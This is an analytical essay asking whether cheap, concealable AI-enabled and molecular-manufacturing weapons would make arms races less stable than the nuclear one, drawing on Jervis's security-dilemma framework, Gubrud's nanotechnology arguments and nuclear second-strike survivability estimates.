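# Would Cheap, Hidden AI Weapons Make Arms Races Less Stable Than Nuclear Ones?

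## Offense, defense and the two kinds of stability

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons in response to one another. In the best-known case, the United States and the Soviet Union accumulated tens of thousands of nuclear warheads during the Cold War but never fired one at each other. In the 1990s and 2000s, a small group of writers considered a race in weapons made by molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which tiny machines would assemble products, including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. Nobody has built such machines. The writers argued that weapons made with them would be cheap, quick to produce and easy to hide, and that a race in such weapons would be far less stable than the nuclear one.

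Some AI-enabled weapons now fit part of that description. An AI-enabled weapon is any weapon whose targeting, navigation, coordination or design depends on AI, such as an autonomous drone or an automated cyber tool. Whether cheap, hidden weapons of this kind would make an arms race less stable than the nuclear one was depends on what makes any arms race stable. Much of the thinking on this goes back to an article by the American political scientist Robert Jervis.

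### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements between them. Each state must therefore protect itself, and the steps it takes often make other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but states seldom have such a harmless option. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct.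 The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British overlooked that the Royal Navy could threaten German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, traces the basic idea of the security dilemma to John Herz in 1950 and Herbert Butterfield in 1951. He also describes the "spiral model" that Jervis built on it, in which two states that seek only security can still fuel a competition and sour their relations. Jervis also explained why the dilemma is more severe in some periods than in others, even though states never have a common government. Its severity depends on two variables. The first is the offense-defense balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender spends to prevent it. The second is distinguishability (Jervis's word is differentiation), meaning how easily others can tell defensive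 weapons or civilian activity from preparations to attack.

### The cost of keeping up

Jervis divides the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, given the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack.

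Arms-race stability, the condition in which neither side gains much by suddenly building more or better weapons, depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's arms. Suppose that each side must add k units of arms to offset one unit of the other's, and that state A begins by adding 100 units. If k is 0.5, state B restores its old level of security by adding 50. A responds with 25 and B with 12.5, and the increments shrink towards zero, so the race ends with A having added about 133 units in total and B about 67. If k is 1.5, B needs 150 units to offset A's original 100. A then needs 225 and B about 338, and the tenth increment is more than 3,800. If k is exactly 1, the increments stay at 100 indefinitely.

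The two sides may face different ratios, since mountains or an ocean may protect one of them. Whether the race dies out then depends on the product of the two ratios. If one ratio is 0.5 and the other is 1.5, each full round multiplies the increments by 0.75, so the race still dies out. A weapon that is hard for one state to defend against therefore does not by itself make a race escalate without limit.

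The calculation assumes that each side wants to recover all the security it has lost, but Jervis points out that governments facing the same threat differ in how much safety they want and what they will give up for it. k may also change as forces grow. A ratio above 1 therefore means there is pressure to keep building, but a state may resist that pressure or run out of money. The state that runs out first is in a difficult position because it can see that its relative strength will only decline.

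### Striking first and striking early

The timing question determines crisis stability, which exists when neither side gains much by striking first when war seems possible. The idea comes mostly from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) defines a nuclear crisis as stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to.

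Suppose a state loses nothing in peace and 100 units if its enemy strikes first. If it would also lose 100 by starting the war itself, no level of suspicion justifies attacking. If it would lose 80, attacking makes sense only when it puts the chance of an imminent enemy attack above 80 percent. If a surprise attack would destroy most of the enemy's weapons on the ground and so cut the loss to 30, a chance just over 30 percent is enough. The rival can make the same calculation, and because each side knows that the other is making it, both have more reason to be suspicious.

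Jervis notes that the answers to the two questions often go together. If a dollar of offense beats a dollar of defense and the budgets are equal, both sides will tend to buy offensive forces and will find it attractive to use them first. But the answers can also differ. In 1914 the armies of Europe attacked because their commanders believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization. The navies, which had been the object of the most famous arms race of the period, stayed on the defensive because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns protected ships in port. A side is tempted to strike first when the enemy's bombers and missiles are easy to destroy before launch, but not when they are vulnerable only on their way to the target. A weapon could thus be cheap to attack with and still offer little reward for going first, so long as the victim's weapons survive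 the attack.

A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike, and a preventive attack because it expects the other side to be stronger later. Pre-emption happens in crises and depends on the advantage of striking first. Prevention requires no crisis, only the belief that the odds are better now than they will be in a few years, and a state that is losing an arms race may end up resorting to it. Bismarck once called preventive war committing suicide from fear of death, though Jervis also quotes him as saying that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises the same worry, noting that writers since Thucydides have counted uneven growth in power among the causes of war, and that AI systems able to speed up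 the development of better AI systems could shift power unusually fast.

Acton argues that arms-race instability and crisis instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for the survival of its nuclear forces can respond to this fear by firing them within minutes or days, raising their alert level within hours or days, redeploying existing weapons over months, or building new ones over years. This framework is useful for other weapons too, because it classifies responses by how long they take. If a state could build a new arsenal in weeks, it could do so during a crisis, whereas Acton treats building weapons as part of a slower arms race.

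*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that such mechanisms have had little to do with actual wars and that Schelling and his colleagues misread the history. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor was a tactical surprise, but it followed months of diplomacy that all sides understood to make war very likely. Most historians now treat the war of 1914 as the result of deliberate political choices, with mobilization timetables playing a lesser role. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, led to no war between them. This objection is strong against the view that weapons alone cause wars, but much weaker against Acton, who accepts that political conflict is the primary driver and claims only that, once relations are badly strained, it matters whether anyone feels pressed to shoot first. Jervis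 also allows that war might have broken out in 1914 even if the generals had understood the strength of the defense. The statistical record on arms races is also less reassuring than the naval example. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite research that associates arms races within an existing rivalry with a markedly higher probability of war, and the present competition over AI is taking place within the rivalry between the United States and China.

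### Four worlds

Putting the offense-defense balance together with distinguishability gives four possible situations, which Jervis calls worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": arms races are likely and crises turn into wars. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. Example: most periods of history, when fortresses stood beside armies that could also march. | 
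| **Attack and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay. Example (hypothetical): both sides keep their nuclear missiles on submarines and both are very good at finding submarines. | "Doubly stable": peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. Example: Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their own technology. |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because statesmen misjudged the balance between offense and defense. Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded them that attack was stronger, and they armed, formed alliances and mobilized accordingly. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Germany and France could each have made their frontiers nearly impregnable without threatening the other. What governments believe about the balance can therefore do as much harm as the balance itself, which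 is worrying for AI because nobody has yet measured its military effects well.

Whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart also matters to the k calculation. The race continues only because B's reply to A looks like a threat to A. If B can reply with fortifications, which cannot be used to invade, A has no reason to respond and the race stops after one exchange. If k is 1.5, B still spends 150 units to offset A's 100, but only once. When offense is far cheaper than defense, however, Jervis expects even peaceful states to give up on protection and buy offensive weapons.

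Offensive and defensive weapons can be hard to tell apart in practice. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Many cases support his view. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. Jervis answers that many weapons are still more useful for one purpose than the other. A force that cannot move, such as a line of forts, is defensive, while heavy mobile artillery, which can destroy forts, is of most use to an attacker. He adds that weapons and strategies that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and sees the same principle behind many countries' laws against carrying concealed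 weapons. That reasoning suggests that a hidden weapon is probably offensive, but Jervis makes an important exception for submarines, whose concealment protects a force meant for retaliation.

### The warning that Jervis takes for granted

When offensive and defensive forces differ, a peaceful state also gains time to respond, because an aggressor must develop and deploy offensive weapons before it can attack. Jervis writes that procurement almost always "cannot be disguised and takes a fair amount of time". A peaceful state therefore need not keep large forces until it sees a rival buying offensive weapons, when it can still take countermeasures.

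The remark is made in passing, but every world except the doubly dangerous one depends on its assumption. In the world where offense has the advantage but can be told apart from defense, peaceful states can stay lightly armed because they expect early warning of the other side's offensive weapons. In the world where defense has the advantage but the two look alike, states judge each other's intentions partly by arms spending, which they must be able to observe. Even in the doubly stable world, aggressors reveal their plans by the weapons they deploy.

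The margin of safety is the time a rival needs to build a decisive force, minus both the time that passes before anyone notices and the time needed to prepare a response. If the weapons take 36 months to build, observers notice after 6, and countermeasures take 24, the threatened state has 6 months to spare. If the rival conceals the program until month 18, the state's countermeasures arrive 6 months too late. A negative margin allows a breakout, which is a rapid move from a small or latent arsenal to a decisive one before rivals can respond.

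If a new technology triples the speed of construction, detection and countermeasures, the original margin shrinks from 6 months to 2 but stays positive. The danger is that construction will speed up while the other two do not.

A negative margin is more dangerous for some states than for others. Jervis argues that a state can tolerate being cheated if a surprise attack cannot destroy it, because it can mobilize late and still survive. When American officials debated the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to tolerate a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

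Jervis's variables do not include cheapness or concealment, so in his framework cheap or hidden weapons can destabilize an arms race only by changing the cost ratio, distinguishability, the warning time or the advantage of striking first. A weapon that halves the cost of attack raises k only if the cost of defense falls by less than half, and sometimes the cheap weapon belongs to the defender. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that a $20,000 missile could reliably stop a half-million-dollar tank, which would let a state buy 25 missiles for the price of each tank. Jervis reports that later studies cast doubt on this conclusion. Kempkey and colleagues find it just as unsettled whether cheap drones favor the defender in Ukraine, where these aircraft have arguably made massed armored assault ruinous.

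Concealment can affect several of the variables at once. Hiding a program's purpose makes attack and defense harder to tell apart, and hiding its existence takes away rivals' warning time. Concealment could also increase the advantage of striking first by letting an attacker approach unseen, or reduce it by keeping the attacker from finding the defender's forces.

### Weapons and models

"AI" can refer here to AI-enabled weapons or to frontier AI, and using the same word for both has caused some confusion. An AI-enabled weapon is military equipment or software used in attack or defense. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes small AI-steered drones from general AI systems that could help advance such narrow military technology.

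Jervis's questions suit the drone reasonably well but the frontier model badly. The drone and whatever shoots it down both have a price, so k has a meaning even if nobody knows its value. A company that spends a billion dollars on training a frontier model has not spent it on offense or on defense, because the result might write software, design a drone or find weaknesses in a power company's network. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for competition over AI as a whole for this reason, while agreeing that such a competition could contain an arms race in military applications. Kempkey and colleagues present the defense analyst Paul Scharre's version of this objection. Scharre adds that military spending on AI has grown far more slowly than spending in a true arms race and that the situation looks more like an ordinary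 security dilemma.

The offensive and defensive uses of a general model are also hard to distinguish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI tools which find software vulnerabilities for defenders can also help attackers find and exploit them. A government that sees a rival training such a system learns little about which use the rival intends. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that present methods for assessing what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same models may each conclude that they are ahead, and enter a confrontation expecting to win.

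A frontier model can also change an arms race without being a weapon itself. If it cuts the time needed to design a drone or the cost of defending a network, it changes the warning time or k for every weapon it affects. An inspector counting drones would see no difference until the new ones appeared.

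## The nanotechnology argument for an unstable arms race

Writers on molecular manufacturing worried more about a new way of making weapons than about any one weapon. In *Systems of Mass Disruption*, Treder (2007) divided weapons of mass destruction into payloads, delivery, targeting and means of production, and considered production the most important. He wrote that advances in the other three would have little effect compared with a general-purpose factory that could reproduce itself. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix had co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small think tank that studied how governments should prepare for such factories.

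### A factory that makes factories

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea of atomically precise manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, describes the mature version as a programmable machine that might fit on a desk. It would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Arrays of tiny mechanical devices would bring reactive molecules together in a set order to build an object from a data file, as a 3D printer does. Drexler calculated that such equipment could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A production system could double its capital stock in the same time, because its products would include more factories.

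Scientists never agreed on whether this could work. According to Open Philanthropy, Britain's Royal Society reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academies identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them, because nobody could predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems. Phoenix was much more confident in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the Federation of American Scientists. He saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. It did not arrive within ten years, and the three-decade period ends in 2033.

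In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, built very small carbon structures by mechanical placement (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The researchers started with tall molecules standing on a silicon surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms. They moved a flat silicon chip towards one molecule until its carbon pair bonded to a prepared spot on the chip. When they drew the chip back, the pair broke away from the molecule and stayed on the chip. They used a fresh molecule for each pair. Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The last step of their longest sequence, which lengthened the second of two neighboring carbon chains, worked in 27 of 32. Their largest pattern contained nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The researchers did all of this at four degrees above absolute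 zero.

Their colleagues at the company also learned to remove atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) redesigned the tool molecule and then removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. They used this method to carve out structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

The 2026 experiments strengthen the case that machines can place atoms by mechanical force, which is the basic step in Drexler's design. Building a kilogram of carbon material this way would mean placing about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and the experiments don't show whether enormous numbers of such devices could work side by side at high speed. Nobody has made a device of this kind that builds any part of itself.

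The ordinary nanotechnology used in sunscreens and coatings is a different technology, and it has not transformed warfare either. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Kosal (2014) traces the claim that nanotechnology has greater potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power to a 1995 speech by the retired American admiral David Jeremiah. She writes that the new class of weapons "remains to be realized". The argument for an unstable arms race therefore concerns a technology that may never exist, but its reasoning could apply to any technology with the assumed properties.

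### Six premises

The phrase "far less stable than the nuclear arms race" comes from Nanotechnology Now's press kit, *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*. It argues in one sentence that states could hide work on these weapons more easily than work on nuclear bombs, would find the weapons simpler to use and control, and would struggle to keep a stockpile because each design would become obsolete almost immediately. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a 1997 conference by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, makes a much fuller argument. Phoenix discussed the arms race in two paragraphs of his 2003 article, while Treder (2005) made it the main subject of *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, lists a fast-moving arms race leading to global war among the technology's dangers. Drexler discussed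 the potential for a miniature arms race in *The stealth threat*, an interview with Siegel (2007) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

These writers relied on six premises, some of which they derived from the design of the factory and some of which they simply asserted.

| Premise | Who argued it | Supposed route to war | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons are easy to hide | Phoenix, Treder, Nanotechnology Now | Rivals cannot judge each other's strength and strike before a hidden threat grows | Mostly asserted, by contrast with the large industry behind nuclear weapons |
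| Weapons are cheap | Gubrud, Phoenix, Treder | Cost no longer restrains a buildup | Derived from factories that copy themselves out of common materials |
| Weapons are quick to mass-produce | Gubrud, Phoenix, Treder | A short delay leaves a state far behind, so nobody dares to wait | Derived from the speed of copying |
| Weapons are soon obsolete | Gubrud, Nanotechnology Now | Old arsenals stop protecting their owners, and a leader may lose its lead unless it attacks | Asserted in the press kit; Gubrud described scenarios |
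| Many states can make them | Gubrud, Phoenix, Treder | More armed rivals, and regional wars that spread | A forecast that development would become cheaper |
| States can make them without foreign trade | Gubrud, Treder | States lose an economic reason to keep the peace | Local production derived; its effect on peace asserted |

The claim that nanotechnology weapons would be easy to hide is prominent but thinly supported. Treder reasoned that nuclear weapons need huge research efforts and industrial plants, which outsiders can track more easily than nanotechnology programs. Phoenix called the factories self-contained and easy to conceal, and Treder added in 2007 that, without effective regulation, weapons could have "almost no detectable signature". These arguments include no estimate of the heat, electricity or raw material that inspectors might look for. A buildup large enough to threaten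 a major power would use a lot of electricity and raw material and give off a lot of heat. The research might also be hard to hide. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field was extremely unlikely to be surprised unless a government ran a secret crash program, and they disagreed about how plausible such a program was.

"Cheap" here means cheap to produce. Gubrud expected the development race to cost billions of dollars, and the cost to rise steeply for any state that wanted the technology a few years before the others. Later states would pay much less, so he thought that several powers would probably acquire it at about the same time. Phoenix estimated that a successful program might need billions of dollars in 2003 but perhaps only $100 million a decade later, which many companies and countries could afford. He did not show how he reached that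 figure, and nobody has yet built the machine.

The writers also disagreed about stockpiles. Treder feared that states would accumulate huge numbers of weapons at little cost, but according to the press kit, the weapons would go out of date too fast to be worth storing. If the press kit is right, a state gains little by building thousands of them early and is better off keeping its designs current and its factories ready. The danger then comes from breakout, because rivals would see a small arsenal and have to guess how quickly it could grow.

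Treder attributed the absence of a third world war to the threat of mutual nuclear destruction and to countries' growing dependence on trade with one another. A state that could make everything it needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers and customers. Gubrud agreed and added that the same factories would cause new quarrels by making it practical to exploit the oceans, Antarctica and space, whose ownership is unsettled. Self-sufficiency could plausibly weaken a motive for peace, but neither man showed how strong that motive is. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

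The press kit's comparison with nuclear weapons has a larger gap, because it leaves Jervis's offense-defense balance unknown. In a passage on crime and terrorism, Nanotechnology Now concedes that "it remains to be seen" whether defensive or offensive technologies will be stronger, and secrecy and speed do not determine which will be.

These writers also tended to conflate preemptive and preventive motives for attack. Phoenix warned that a temporary advantage would tempt its holder into a "preemptive strike", and Treder wrote of preemptive strikes to prevent proliferation. Both attacks would be preventive, so making forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack would help only if it convinced the leading side that its advantage was useless.

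### Gubrud's two claims

Gubrud used his terms more carefully, distinguishing arms-race stability from crisis stability as Cold War theorists did. He argued that molecular manufacturing would destroy both, each by a separate mechanism.

Gubrud's argument starts with machines that copy themselves, perhaps every fifteen minutes, until they run short of material or energy, which might take only hours. They would then build more specialized production machines, which would build the weapons. Each of these stages would also take minutes to hours, and the whole buildup might take a day. A state that started one copying cycle late would have roughly half its rival's forces, and Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might be enough to guarantee the success of a surprise attack. No state could therefore let a hostile rival start alone, and each would be tempted to start first. He concluded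 that self-replicating production "virtually guarantees" an unstable race between rivals with similar technology and resources.

Given the copying speed, delay does put a state at a serious disadvantage. Whether the delay is fatal depends on the offense-defense balance, which Gubrud leaves out of this step. If a state needs only half a unit of arms to offset each unit of its rival's, it can fall a full cycle behind and still be safe. If the two states have equal resources, the slower one also reaches the same ceiling one cycle later, so the leader would have to attack almost at once to use its lead.

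Gubrud answers that rivals would never be equal, because one side's machines would copy themselves faster or its territory would hold more raw material. A state that knew it was weaker might start building early and in secret, then feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it. An established power that saw a newcomer catching up might attack to avoid being overtaken. He also admits that early systems would probably be slower, use more energy and need special equipment such as vats of fluid, which implies that the first generation would be less destabilizing than later ones.

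Even after exhausting the available resources, each side would keep rearranging and improving its forces and would try to gain control of more matter in the oceans and in space. This leads to Gubrud's second claim, about places where no border separates the two forces.

During the Cold War, missile submarines could hide in the ocean, which gave their owners a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Gubrud argued that swarms of tiny sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident submarine. The two sides would instead fill the sea with small weapons, each side's mixed in with the other's. An attacker could send a secret, encrypted order for all its weapons to strike at the same instant. The victim's weapons might be programmed to hit back automatically, but a warning can travel no faster than light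 and takes more time to process and relay. The shorter the time between launch and impact, the greater the attacker's advantage.

The time from launch to impact would also shrink as the arsenals grew, because a thousandfold increase in the number of devices in a given volume of water cuts the average distance between neighbors about tenfold. In this argument, a bigger arsenal makes a surprise attack more attractive, so an unstable arms race also makes crises unstable. Gubrud thought this applied even more strongly to satellites and weapons in low orbit, where some attacks might arrive at the speed of light. Along land borders, the warning time would be very short but would not keep falling towards zero.

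The argument for this second mechanism is careful but includes no numbers. A light-speed signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross 3,000 kilometers, and a projectile moving at 5 kilometers a second covers 50 meters in that time. A projectile could therefore hit its target before an alarm traveled 3,000 kilometers only if the opposing devices were within about 50 meters of each other, although beam weapons could do so from much farther away. Packing devices that closely requires an enormous buildup, so the claim about crises depends heavily on the claim about production, and also on states letting their forces mingle. Gubrud wanted a global treaty to ban destructive devices in orbit, and considered this probably the most important new step in arms control then available.

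### The same dangers without assemblers

Gubrud wrote that "most of the points" also followed from advanced AI, even if self-replicating assemblers proved unworkable. He defined advanced AI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over essentially any industrial or military task that needs human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. He thought people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A state whose factories and forces ran themselves could order them into action "without delay or resistance". A fully automated production system could also, in principle, replicate itself.

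Gubrud conceded that ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly, which considerably weakens his arms-race claim. If copying took a year instead of fifteen minutes, a state that started a month late would be only about 6 percent behind. AI could still remove the shortage of workers and engineers, and make weapons obsolete sooner by speeding up the design of new ones. His premise about trade applies less well to automated factories, which still need metals and components that may come from abroad, while an assembler was supposed to use whatever material was nearby.

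As an illustration, Phoenix asked readers to imagine a million unmanned aircraft with onboard pattern recognition and navigation. These are AI-enabled weapons, and molecular manufacturing is relevant only as a way to make a million of them cheaply.

Gubrud also thought assemblers would be more dangerous if they came after advanced AI, because the AI could help to design and deploy them too quickly for anyone to control. He thought the world would have a better chance to understand what self-replicating capital meant if assemblers came early. AI is now far ahead of assemblers, so events are following the order he thought more dangerous.

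### Why the race might not start, or might not end in war

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, doubt that a race is inevitable. They point out that only ten of about 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two engaged in an open-ended nuclear arms race. They see no comparable race in chemical or biological weapons. They also cite Drexler and Dennis Pamlin (2013) to support the view that a race in this technology might never happen and might not lead to war if it did. The record shows that states often leave available weapons unbuilt, but it is weaker evidence about weapons that almost anyone could afford, because the expense and difficulty of making nuclear weapons may be partly why so few states have them.

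Their more original point is about which weapons states would choose to make. They argue that most states have been moving towards precise weapons with low explosive yield, which do their job with less death and destruction. These weapons are expensive. If molecular manufacturing made them cheap, the United States and Russia might find it easier to give up nuclear weapons, and the risk of a nuclear winter would fall. But states are more likely to use precise weapons than nuclear ones, which may be why the press kit lists "easier to use and control" as a source of instability.

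Umbrello and Baum worry more about terrorists and rogue states, which could build powerful arsenals small enough to conceal, although the same technology would provide better sensors for finding them. They think these harms might cancel out the gains from disarmament, but tentatively expect a net benefit. They do not quantify the harms or the gains, and they do not address Gubrud's mechanisms. Cheap precision weapons could help two willing governments disarm but still leave them exposed to a rival that could multiply its forces in a day.

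Treder acknowledged that uncertainty about an enemy's strength could make states more cautious. He expected the temptation to strike first to outweigh this caution, because response times would fall and attacks on an enemy's visible resources would become more accurate. But if the weapons were as easy to hide as he believed, a first strike would miss much of the enemy's force, and the attacker would have reason to fear retaliation.

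Gubrud also thought that states could limit the race by agreement. He saw the sheer mass of weapons as its most threatening feature, and argued that a promise not to mass-produce them, or prepare facilities to do so, was "not an unverifiable commitment". Treaty partners would let one another monitor their territory. He expected a weak arrangement of this kind to collapse in a serious crisis, and thought it far easier to set one up in peacetime than to stop a race already under way. Such verification would work best against early systems, which need special facilities. It would be much less reassuring against the mature systems he described. These could build their own facilities as needed, so a state could keep its promise until the day it began mass production.

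Phoenix argued that once the weapons or factories had spread, preventing guerrillas from using them would take inspection of "literally every cubic millimeter" or constant surveillance of whole populations. He therefore suggested that a single international program develop the technology and build in restrictions from the start. Open Philanthropy reports a similar idea from Drexler, who thought designers could limit the factories to a range of products that excluded weapons.

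Gubrud's most consequential concession is that he expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology had become very refined. Even then, he doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal. He suggested that a nation might get around this deterrent by using machines to dig deep shelters for its entire population, produce interceptors in almost any number, or send insect-sized devices into enemy territory to disable warheads. But all of these schemes assume that one side is far ahead. He thought it implausible that any nation would ever have such a lead, though he expected the fear of one to drive the race anyway. A nuclear power that was falling behind could respond by building more warheads and hiding them better, and the new factories might eventually allow arsenals of millions.

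Gubrud concludes that "deterrence will become obsolete", but the body of his paper supports a narrower claim. His most careful account of the instability covers only a confrontation without a "balance of terror" that holds both sides back. If enough nuclear weapons survived to preserve that balance, two states could race to fill the oceans with machines and still have a strong reason not to attack. Nuclear disarmament, which Umbrello and Baum count as the technology's main military benefit, would remove that reason. Gubrud also wanted disarmament, but alongside an international security system that would end armed confrontation between states.

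## What kept the nuclear arms race stable, and what did not

The balance of terror that Gubrud expected to outlast the first nanotechnology weapons depends on each side's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a first strike. During the Cold War, neither superpower could stop a large missile attack on its cities. Jervis describes the result as a triumph of deterrence and argues that it affects an arms race in the same way as a strong defense would, even though nuclear weapons might seem to give the offense an overwhelming advantage.

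### Why retaliation works like defense

Jervis gives four reasons. First, security is cheap. When he wrote in 1978, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one percent of its national product, and most of that money insured against the worst imaginable cases. Second, both sides can be secure at once, because one side's ability to retaliate does not remove the other's. Third, each side can keep this ability even if its rival's forces change greatly, because protecting some weapons costs much less than acquiring the means to destroy them all. Fourth, neither side has a reason to strike first in a crisis. In terms of the k calculation, a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on a disarming strike for much less than a dollar, so the race should die out.

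Deterrence also reverses the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". A missile that can only hit cities is defensive, because its owner would have no reason to fire it except in retaliation. Interceptors and shelters that protect cities are offensive, because they might allow their owner to attack without suffering retaliation. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses in a 1972 treaty.

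The nuclear race was stable in the sense that neither superpower could gain much by building more weapons, but both kept building. The world's stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 weapons in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). Jervis's account suggests two explanations for the buildup. A missile in a silo can hit a city in retaliation or an enemy silo in a first strike, so when one side added missiles for its own security, the other could see preparations for an attack. Deterrence also depends on resolve, and a government that did not answer its rival's buildup might look weak.

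### How many missiles survive

Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker aims two warheads at each. If every warhead has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target, a missile survives only when both warheads fail. That happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so about 40 missiles survive.

These numbers are close to recent estimates. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Daryl Press (2023) calculates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance today. If Russia had 1,000 silos, 210 missiles would have survived in 1985 and 40 would survive now. The main change is better guidance, which has cut the median miss from 183 meters to about 120. Submarine-launched missiles have improved even more. In *Nuclear Deterrence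 in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center brief, Keir Lieber and Press estimate that one submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance three decades later.

The table shows how many of 1,000 missiles would survive, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

| American warhead | Chance of destroying a silo | One per silo | Two per silo | Three per silo |
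|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile, 1985 | 9% | 910 | 828 | 754 |
| Minuteman III, 1985 | 54% | 458 | 210 | 96 |
| Minuteman III, 2023 | 80% | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Submarine missile, 2017 | 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Planners used to stop at two warheads per silo because one warhead's explosion could destroy those arriving after it. Press argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem, which makes the last column realistic for the first time. But aiming three warheads at each of 1,000 silos would take 3,000 warheads, about three-quarters of all those deployed worldwide. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear states together had 4,012 warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases in January 2026.

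In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, warned against assuming that any force that survived an attack would be enough to deter one. A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime and survive the attack. Its commanders must then decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defenses and destroy their targets despite any shelters. If 40 surviving missiles each had an 80 percent chance of receiving the order, an 80 percent chance of reaching enemy territory and an 80 percent chance of getting past the defenses, about 20 would get through. The order is the weakest point because one broken communications link could keep it from reaching all 40 missiles.

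Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 if they had no shelters, but that about 60 would be needed if they had strong shelters. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders expected to lose an empire by waiting, they might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk.

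Press divides today's experts into optimists, who think that a small chance of losing a couple of cities would deter almost anyone, and pessimists, who want retaliation to be certain and devastating because they think deterrence has to work even on an enraged or desperate enemy. Governments have nearly always held their own forces to the pessimists' standard. For decades China was the exception. It kept a vulnerable arsenal and said it did not need assured retaliation.

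In peacetime, the prospect of 40 retaliating missiles should deter any government that has something to lose. An attacker also could not count on only 40 surviving, because nobody has ever tried such an attack. If each warhead's true chance of success were 60 percent instead of 80, 160 missiles would survive. The pessimists have a better case when war already seems certain, because a government would then compare 40 incoming missiles with the 1,000 it might face if it waited, rather than with none.

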